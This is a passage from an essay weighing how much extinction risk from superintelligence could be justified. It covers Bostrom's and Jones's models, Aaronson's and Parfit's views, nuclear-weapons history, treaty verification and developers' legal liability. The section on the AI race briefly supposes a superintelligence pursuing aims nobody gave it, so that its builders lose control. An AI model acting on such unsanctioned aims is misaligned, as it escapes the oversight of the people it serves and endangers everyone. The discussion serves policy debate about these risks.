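|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

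So when the danger is large and research makes steady progress, the best choice in the model is often to delay launch by some years, but not until the technology is safe. If a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date is 9.4 years away, when there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies.

The model also seems to exaggerate the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, more than three times the real number. Most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die next year, because deaths are concentrated in old age. If the risk started at Hubinger's 10% and research reduced it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula would favor an immediate launch, but with the real death rate of about 0.8% it would favor waiting about four years. People who care only about those now alive have more reason to wait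 than the table suggests.

In his more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says none of this is a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

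Even a perfectly timed launch would suit some people much better than others. If a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with five years to live should want the launch today, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. The comparison with surgery seems weakest to me here, because a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, and a hospital wouldn't operate on healthy children because patients on another ward were running out of time.

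Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier, because the old and the sick have the least to lose. But the young would then bear a risk that many of them have no reason to want.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

In a footnote, Bostrom mentions that *x* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. A reader in the online discussion of the paper pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies would then be exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. The reader argued that the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

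Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". The model leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He also thinks that killing a random part of the population may be different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery that killed 97% of people would also leave people with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

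These are good reasons not to call Bostrom a defender of mass murder, but they are also reasons not to rely on the model. If it matters whether people die by someone's act, or how fairly the deaths are distributed, then we can't use life expectancy to determine how much risk is permissible. The reader added that the later versions have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date comes when the risk is still 32%.

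Other readers objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to go on after them, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but that people also love their parents, who need an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. That may be right about relatives, but it doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue, which no opposing wish offsets. Bostrom said that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has put off and may never write.

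One critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, we probably wouldn't be here. Bostrom had already told another reader that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, comparing it to one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories have seats. He answered the critic by noting that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. I can't find a politician who holds that last view, and the critic's reply seems right.

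In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. He suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he doubts that they would. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom told another critic that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but that somebody can still work out the odds to help the patient decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify going ahead without people's consent.

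Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. In one of his later models, Bostrom assumes that death rates fall steeply before the launch, and finds that a longer pause is then best. If people knew that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense, since most of them would live to see it. So anyone who wants a cure for old age has a reason to fund ordinary research on ageing, which doesn't endanger everyone else.

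### What extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts from money instead of lifespans. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and he asks how long people should let it run.

The answer depends on the ratio between the value of a year of life and a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly 6. Running the AI for another year therefore costs 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and gains 10%, so it is worth doing. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. They should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches 10, because the cost then equals the gain.

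How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the last, so there is a limit to how much wellbeing consumption can provide. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of about 4%.

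The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from another year is 12% and the gain is 10%, so people should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1. Jones admits that both risk figures are made up.

In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for several kinds of success, including a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich and medical advances that raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

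| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing, and economists often assume a γ above 1. If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth wouldn't justify Hubinger's 10% risk. But if AI also doubled lifespans, the benefits could justify well over 10%. Longer lives can offset a risk of death in a way that money can't, because the gain and the loss are both measured in years of life.

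The developers' case therefore depends heavily on medicine. At those values of γ, a company that promises only faster growth could justify a risk of a few per cent at most. One that promises much longer lives has to show that it can deliver them and explain why people couldn't get those extra years more safely by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model to include pauses. After fixing an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

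People would also disagree about the right γ. Jones expects the poor to be more willing to gamble, because extra money would do more for them. He told SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, they are the wrong people to set the limit on risk for everyone else.

### Aaronson's 2%

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimated, without a model, how much risk he would accept. In *Should GPT exist?*, written in February 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction comes to 164 million expected deaths.

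Some readers mistook the 2% risk Aaronson would accept for his estimate of the actual risk. The difference matters because someone who would accept a 2% risk but believes the real risk is 20% would have to oppose the technology. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson corrected the mistake and estimated the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction, which also happened to be about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

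Aaronson's 2% limit was for a single gamble. If a company accepted that much risk with every new model, the risks would add up, as Häggström warned, and humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. A limit on risk therefore has to cover the combined risk of all releases by every company.

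The blogger Scott Alexander answered Aaronson with a gambling example. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a gambler with $1,000 can guess a coin toss correctly 75% of the time, and each bet is double or nothing. Betting everything five times in a row gives the highest average result, about $7,600, but leaves a 76% chance of losing it all. Betting half each time is wiser. Alexander considers technology a wonderful bet overall, and thinks society should take many risks that it could recover from. But developing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything. If people developed ten such technologies, each with even odds of destroying the world, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

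This argument is strong against making such bets repeatedly but weaker against making just one. There might be only one to make if the first successful superintelligence protected people from all the later ones, as some developers hope. But nobody knows in advance which release that would be, and each earlier release could carry its own risk.

### People who would never be born

Almost all the calculations so far have counted only people alive now. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps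 another billion years, so the 1% who survived the first war could have a vast number of descendants.

Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that safety matters far more than speed, which is nearly the opposite of what his 2026 paper suggests. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a delay of ten million years loses only 1% of that future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point.

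Häggström quotes a stronger claim from Bostrom's 2013 paper, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This follows if the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, since a hundred-millionth of 10¹⁶ is 100 million. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took this literally, and he now feels the same about the 2026 paper. The two papers support opposite conclusions but share a weakness. Each multiplies a probability by a benefit so large, whether 1,400 years of life or 10¹⁶ lives, that hardly anything else can affect the result.

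People who hold a person-affecting view reply that nobody suffers from never being born. They think extinction is terrible for those it kills, and for those who hoped that their children or their life's work would outlast them, but that it harms no one else. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an essay that defends faster development, gives a more practical reply. It argues that only short-term effects can be predicted with any reliability, so governments should be very reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on people today for speculative benefits over billions of years.

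That is a sensible attitude to most policies, but the long-term effect of extinction is unusually easy to predict. If everyone dies this century, nobody will be alive in the next. It is still hard to predict whether slowing AI down would make extinction less likely, and the essay's doubts are much more convincing on that question.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Only 23% agreed with Parfit that the difference between the second and third is greater than the difference between the first and second. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. It reached 77% when the researchers told participants that humanity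 would have a very long and much better future if it survived.

Most people therefore seem to focus on the immediate deaths, and give more weight to the future when there are no deaths to distract them or when the future sounds wonderful. The experiments can't show which answer is right. But they do mean that critics can't assume the public shares Parfit's view, and that developers who promise a utopia are describing the kind of future that makes extinction seem worst.

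### The same figures under both views

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of extinction, as Hubinger's estimate might suggest, and that research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. Suppose also that other dangers, such as engineered plagues, have a 0.1% chance each year of wiping out humanity until a superintelligence can prevent them.

Given Bostrom's death rates, someone who holds the person-affecting view should launch AI now. Someone who holds the impersonal view mainly wants humanity to survive, and should wait as long as each year of research removes more risk than other dangers add. If research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year and other dangers add 0.1 percentage points, they should wait about 22 years, until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%.

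| | Launch now | Wait 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction from the launch | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 90% | 97% |
| Average remaining life of people alive today | 1,260 years | About 820 years |

Waiting reduces the average living person's life expectancy by about 440 years, because many would die before the launch. It also raises humanity's chance of survival by seven percentage points. If the future could last a billion years, that adds 70 million years on average, for a delay of 22 years. The two views therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same probabilities. With the real death rate, a person-affecting thinker would wait about four years, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

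The impersonal view doesn't always favour a long wait. If other dangers had a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, the best delay would be little more than a year. Jones found a stranger exception, in which AI doubles lifespans and the number of births stays the same. Twice as many people would then be alive at any time, for as long as humanity lasted, so someone who simply added up all future wellbeing would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in return. But this assumes that people must take the risk now or give up the longer lives for good. If they could have them a few decades later at a much lower risk, most of the reason to take the risk now would disappear.

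The impersonal view also gives only weak support for never building superintelligence. If other dangers carried a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average. If superintelligence could remove those dangers, launching it would give humanity a far longer expected future, even with a 10% risk of extinction from the launch. Concern for future generations can therefore justify a pause of several decades, but a permanent ban would need another justification, such as evidence that the risk from AI will never fall or that a superintelligence wouldn't protect anyone.

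## Comparing the technology with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that governments built and kept even though they knew it could kill a large part of humanity. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling on the world to give the risk of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as "pandemics and nuclear war". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still cites the signers' expertise as a reason to take the danger seriously.

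The signers only said which problems deserved attention, but others have since drawn more from the comparison. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told the news agency AFP that AI needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given the following week, the only nuclear comparison is with power stations. He wants governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to make developers carry liability insurance. These requests are quite different, because arms control limits a weapon that nobody should ever use, while a licence lets a company run a reactor once it has shown the reactor is safe.

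Someone who likens AI to nuclear weapons may mean that the harm would be as great, that countries are in the same kind of race, that the scientists have the same duties, or that a treaty could control the technology. Any of these could be true without the others.

### How alike the harms are

A full-scale nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and perhaps billions through famine afterwards, though it is doubtful that it could kill everyone. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI are at least as bad, so the comparison of scale is fair. But the evidence that nuclear weapons can cause mass death is much stronger, because two bombs destroyed two cities in 1945.

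Nuclear weapons also weaken the critics' premise that society allows nothing else at such odds. Governments have run some risk of nuclear war every year since 1945, though nobody knows how large it was. Suppose it was 1% a year, close to the 1.05% that Hubinger's estimate implies for AI. The chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war would then have been

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 44%.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are therefore compatible with a yearly risk as large as Hubinger's figure. Rendall and colleagues think this record has made states complacent, and they say deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run.

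The public has probably put up with odds like these from nuclear weapons for most of a century, and a developer could cite this in reply to critics. But it doesn't show that anyone was right to impose those odds. Few of the people at risk had any say, and the governments concerned have mostly defended their weapons as a way to stop other governments from using theirs. AI developers can use the nuclear precedent as a moral defence only if this deterrence argument is sound and also applies to AI.

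### Whether it can be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The retaliation itself would be hard to justify, because it would come too late to save the country that made the threat and would kill millions of people who had no part in the attack. Many moralists have held that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong, which Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle. The principle also covers conditional intentions. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes.

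The principle implies that if retaliation would be wrong, sincerely threatening it is also wrong. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin attributes this view to the philosopher Anthony Kenny. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny describes the puzzle as a dispute between people who want to scrap weapons that no one could use in a sane or moral war and people who want to keep them to prevent nuclear war.

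Kavka thinks the principle fails in one kind of situation, where a country can prevent a terrible attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. The intention would very probably prevent the attack. The retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less, and if the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. For example, a rival might have a 10% chance of attacking and killing 100 million people if there is no threat. A sincere threat would reduce the chance to 1%, but an attack would then lead to retaliation that kills another 100 million.

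- No threat: 0.10 × 100 million = 10 million expected deaths
- Sincere threat: 0.01 × 200 million = 2 million expected deaths

The threat saves eight million expected lives, although carrying it out would only add to the dead. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention even when acting on it would be wrong. Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but this one matters because it changes what the rival does, and the person who forms it may have no wish to carry it out.

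Then he finds a second paradox. A good and rational leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong can't sincerely intend it, just as most people can't intend to do something tomorrow if they are sure they will have overwhelming reason not to. To protect the country, the leader would have to become less good or less rational. The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, but doubted that real deterrence fits the puzzle. An enemy who faces thousands of missiles can't be confident that nobody will fire them, whatever their owners intend. That seems right, and it makes Kavka's argument less important for actual policy than it looks.

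In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the American National Conference of Catholic Bishops condemned any attack on a city, even in retaliation for the destruction of American cities, and any intention to kill innocent people as part of deterrence. The bishops still accepted deterrence on the conditions that it serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, that the country seek enough weapons to deter an attack rather than superiority, and that it treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament. A decade later, in *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace*, they repeated these conditions and reported that some people thought they should withdraw their acceptance because the Soviet threat had ended.

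The bishops also considered whether unintended harm can be just as unacceptable as intended harm. US officials had assured them that American plans did not target civilians as such. But the plans listed 60 "military" targets within Moscow alone, and officials conceded that hitting such targets in a large exchange would kill nearly as many people as aiming at civilians. The bishops replied that it would be perverse to justify a weapon that "unintentionally" killed a million people because they lived near a target. To be acceptable, an attack must not aim at innocent people, and the harm it does them as a side effect must not be out of proportion to the good it achieves.

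AI developers do better than nuclear planners on the first test. No company wants an AI catastrophe or threatens anyone with it, so the Wrongful Intentions Principle gives no reason to condemn them. The second test is harder for them, since killing a large part of humanity by accident would be out of proportion to almost any good. The bishops were also judging a risk. They opposed starting even a small nuclear war because they thought it was unlikely to stay small. The same reasoning has much less force for someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million.

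The defence of deterrence doesn't transfer well to AI either. Nuclear weapons can deter without ever being launched, but a superintelligence has to be running to cure diseases. If Hubinger is right about the danger, it would come from running the system, so developers couldn't produce the benefits without taking the risk. The Manhattan Project's closest parallel was the fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and accidentally kill everyone.

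### Scientists who objected to the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began research on the bomb in 1939. He said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that he wanted Britain to have a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he admitted that this argument served to quiet his conscience. He later joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

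Holdren, in *Retrospective*, describes Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race to build a bomb. Rotblat asked why others who had joined because of Germany stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

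Rotblat's departure didn't slow the project down, and it could hardly have persuaded anybody else. Security officers had accused him of spying, and although their evidence collapsed, they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Coxon could tell more than 100 million people overnight. A resignation may therefore do more good now than in 1944, so Rotblat's case is poor evidence that quitting achieves nothing. It is better evidence that a justification can expire, because his reason for building the bomb depended on a fact about Germany, and he stopped when that fact changed. He didn't consider himself especially virtuous, and forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

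Some who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, warned against dropping it on Japan without notice. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating it first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The committee expected the arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years later, in August 1949.

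Much of the argument was strategic. Franck's committee thought that a nation which had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to persuade others to join a ban. If a ban was hopeless, they preferred to keep the bomb secret for longer and extend the American lead. Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, one of Stimson's aides lied to put him off. A panel of senior scientists then rejected the proposal. They believed no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*.

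Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then appealed directly to the president. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. They left the choice to him, though the petition is sometimes remembered as a demand never to use the bomb. In his cover letter to the *Szilard Petition* (1945), Szilard told colleagues that he was relying on "purely moral considerations", and that they would have less excuse for silence than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. According to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

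All these scientists thought that their expert knowledge gave them a duty to warn. Franck's committee said its members belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. AI researchers who expect a catastrophe are in a similar position, so the claim that the two groups have similar duties seems strongest for the duty to warn. But this duty was much harder to fulfil in 1945, when the warnings had to stay secret and officials could keep them from the president.

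### The vote against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led the United States to consider building the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission on whether to begin an all-out effort. They thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, with an explosive effect hundreds of times that of existing bombs. All eight members present opposed the effort.

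They weren't pacifists, and in the same report they recommended a larger supply of nuclear material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They thought the Super was different because its explosive power had no upper limit, its use would mean slaughtering civilians, and it had no known peaceful application.

Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment. They wrote that the Super "should never be produced" because the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They doubted that the Russians would have one within a decade, and thought an American effort wouldn't deter them from trying. If the Russians did build and use one, the six believed, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super.

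Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even harsher language. They called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted the president to tell the public that starting to develop it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles. But they also wanted him to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. The pledge didn't require much trust, because nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and Fermi and Rabi thought instruments would very probably detect preparations that had reached the testing stage. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* reverses the two positions, with Oppenheimer proposing a mutual ban and Fermi rejecting the weapon whatever the Soviets did.

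The Atomic Energy Commission wrote in a memorandum to the government, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not finally settle the question of the hydrogen bomb, and the decision went to Truman. In January 1950 he ordered the work to continue. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952 and the Soviet Union followed in 1955, so the majority had been too optimistic about the Russians. Oppenheimer changed his mind after 1951, when a new design by Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam showed that the bomb would work. Milestone Documents attributes the change to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably make one too.

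Historians still disagree about whether the Soviets would have matched American restraint. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, disagreed, writing in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. The Soviets had also begun serious work before Truman decided, so they weren't simply reacting to him.

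Sakharov knew the Soviet side far better than York did, and his view suggests that the majority's hope of leading by example was naive. It is a weaker objection to the plan of Fermi and Rabi, because the United States could have made the offer, watched for a test and resumed work if it detected one. Truman never made the offer, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Trying it would probably have carried little risk as long as America had plenty of atomic bombs. An AI company that paused might have no such reserve, which is one reason to treat the replaceability argument separately.

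### Whether the AI race is like the arms race

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of an AI race into three. A country might lose to its rival, the competition might start a war, or people might lose control of the technology. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. They could also make nuclear war itself more likely, for instance if a government let AI make launch decisions, or feared that a rival's superintelligence could find and destroy its submarines.

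Loss of control has no real equivalent in the nuclear race. Whichever country built a hydrogen bomb first would control when it was used. If a superintelligence has aims that nobody gave it, the country that builds it first gains no advantage and may be the first to suffer. A government that believes in this danger therefore has less reason to race than governments had in 1949. But a government that dismisses the danger as science fiction will see an ordinary arms race with an enormous advantage for the winner.

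How hard each side is racing is also unclear. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has allowed the export of some powerful chips to China. China's private intentions may well differ. Still, the Manhattan Project is a good reason to be careful about assuming that a rival is racing, because for much of the war its scientists were racing against a German bomb that the Germans had stopped trying to build.

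Bengio told the Security Council that the race is "not a law of nature" and that companies which say they would slow down if they could are able to, but that nobody should count on them doing so. The same seems true of 1949. Truman had a real choice, but stopping would have been easier for him if he had known that Stalin would stop too.

### What nuclear treaties achieved

The earliest plan for controlling nuclear technology was more ambitious than the treaties that followed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed.

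| Treaty | Agreed | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | 1963 | Bans tests in the air, in space and under water | The main signatories moved their tests underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Most countries renounce nuclear weapons; those that have them promise to negotiate disarmament | Almost all countries joined, but nine now have the weapons |
| Comprehensive test ban | 1996 | Bans every nuclear explosion | It has never come into force |
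| Prohibition treaty | 2017 | Bans making, having or using the weapons | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

The 1963 test ban treaty is the best evidence that one side's restraint can lead to agreement. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops recounts that President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing, and that a month later the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a limited ban. Kennedy's promise covered only tests in the atmosphere, so he gave up less than the bishops' account suggests. An earlier halt, which the nuclear powers began in 1958 without a treaty, ended when the Soviets resumed testing in 1961. The 1963 ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't slow the arms race much, and most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests came after it.

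The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did more. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer did, though alliances and the expense of a bomb also held countries back. The countries that already had the weapons did much less to meet their own obligations under the treaty, and in 1983 the bishops complained that those countries had broken their promise to reduce their arsenals. The 2017 treaty has had even less effect on them, since it binds only the states that join it and none of them has.

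Nuclear treaties have been fairly good at stopping countries from acquiring a weapon and poor at making them give one up. This record favours an early agreement on superintelligence, because nobody has one to surrender. Six members of the General Advisory Committee made much the same point when they wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the Super could work. The treaty record doesn't favour an agreement requiring the leading companies to surrender systems they already sell.

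The wide civilian use of AI is another obstacle to a halt. Few people besides the bomb makers would have lost much from a ban on the Super, whereas a halt to AI development would affect hospitals, software firms and anyone with shares in AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes a treaty that would let people keep using existing AI and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but accepts that the world would lose some benefits and that industry and financial markets would suffer. However, every government has an interest in avoiding the catastrophe, because no state wants an AI that it can't control, while states do want nuclear weapons because they can destroy an enemy.

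### Counting uranium and counting chips

Franck's committee said that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" to prevent a nuclear arms race. It proposed that an international board either ration uranium ore or track every pound of it. Inspectors can check such records because a bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants.

Computer chips seem a promising target for controls, as uranium is for nuclear weapons. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips made in a few factories, and large data centres use enough electricity to be detected. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing chips and tracks new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would forbid training runs that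 use more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations in total, and would approve and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, though, a chip becomes more useful as people find better ways to train models. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² after *t* years, where

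3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2.

In a little over four years, a developer could therefore train a model at today's forbidden level without anyone's approval. To prevent this, the drafters would restrict the research that produces these improvements. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. They would check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Such checks seem much less reliable than weighing plutonium, because a researcher can have a good idea without any equipment.

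Inspectors would have other difficulties. Knowing where the chips are isn't enough, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. A developer could also train and test a dangerous model inside one building, without anything like the explosion that Fermi and Rabi expected their instruments to detect. A spy could copy the finished model, which nobody can do with a warhead.

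An AI treaty is still possible, and the concentration of chip production helps while it lasts. But these differences make delay more harmful than it was for nuclear weapons. If governments wait ten years to control AI, the dangerous models may by then run on ordinary computers, whereas inspectors can still count the same uranium and plutonium under a nuclear treaty signed ten years late.

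## What responsibility falls on developers who believe the danger

Until governments agree on controls, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to continue their work. Some of the people involved think it could kill everyone. In American criminal law, a person's beliefs about a danger can determine whether they are guilty of a serious crime or a minor one.

### What recklessness requires

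The usual definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Under the Code, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, if doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is only negligent. Recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, or murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life, while negligently causing a death is a lesser offence. The Code also makes it an offence to recklessly put people in danger of death, even if nobody gets hurt.

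There is no fixed probability at which a risk becomes "substantial." The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient, because the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon isn't reckless, but someone who takes a much smaller risk with another person's life for fun may well be. A 10% chance of killing everyone would surely count as substantial. A developer accused of recklessness would therefore have to argue that the company either wasn't aware of such a risk or had a good enough reason to take it.

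Awareness is harder to prove for a company than for a person, and Hubinger gave his figure as a personal estimate. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the groups want to block the companies from developing AI models and accuse them of knowingly creating catastrophic risks. The groups sued under a California law on unfair business practices, so they don't have to prove the crime of recklessness. But much of the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the developers' own words, including Amodei's 25% and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the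 meantime.

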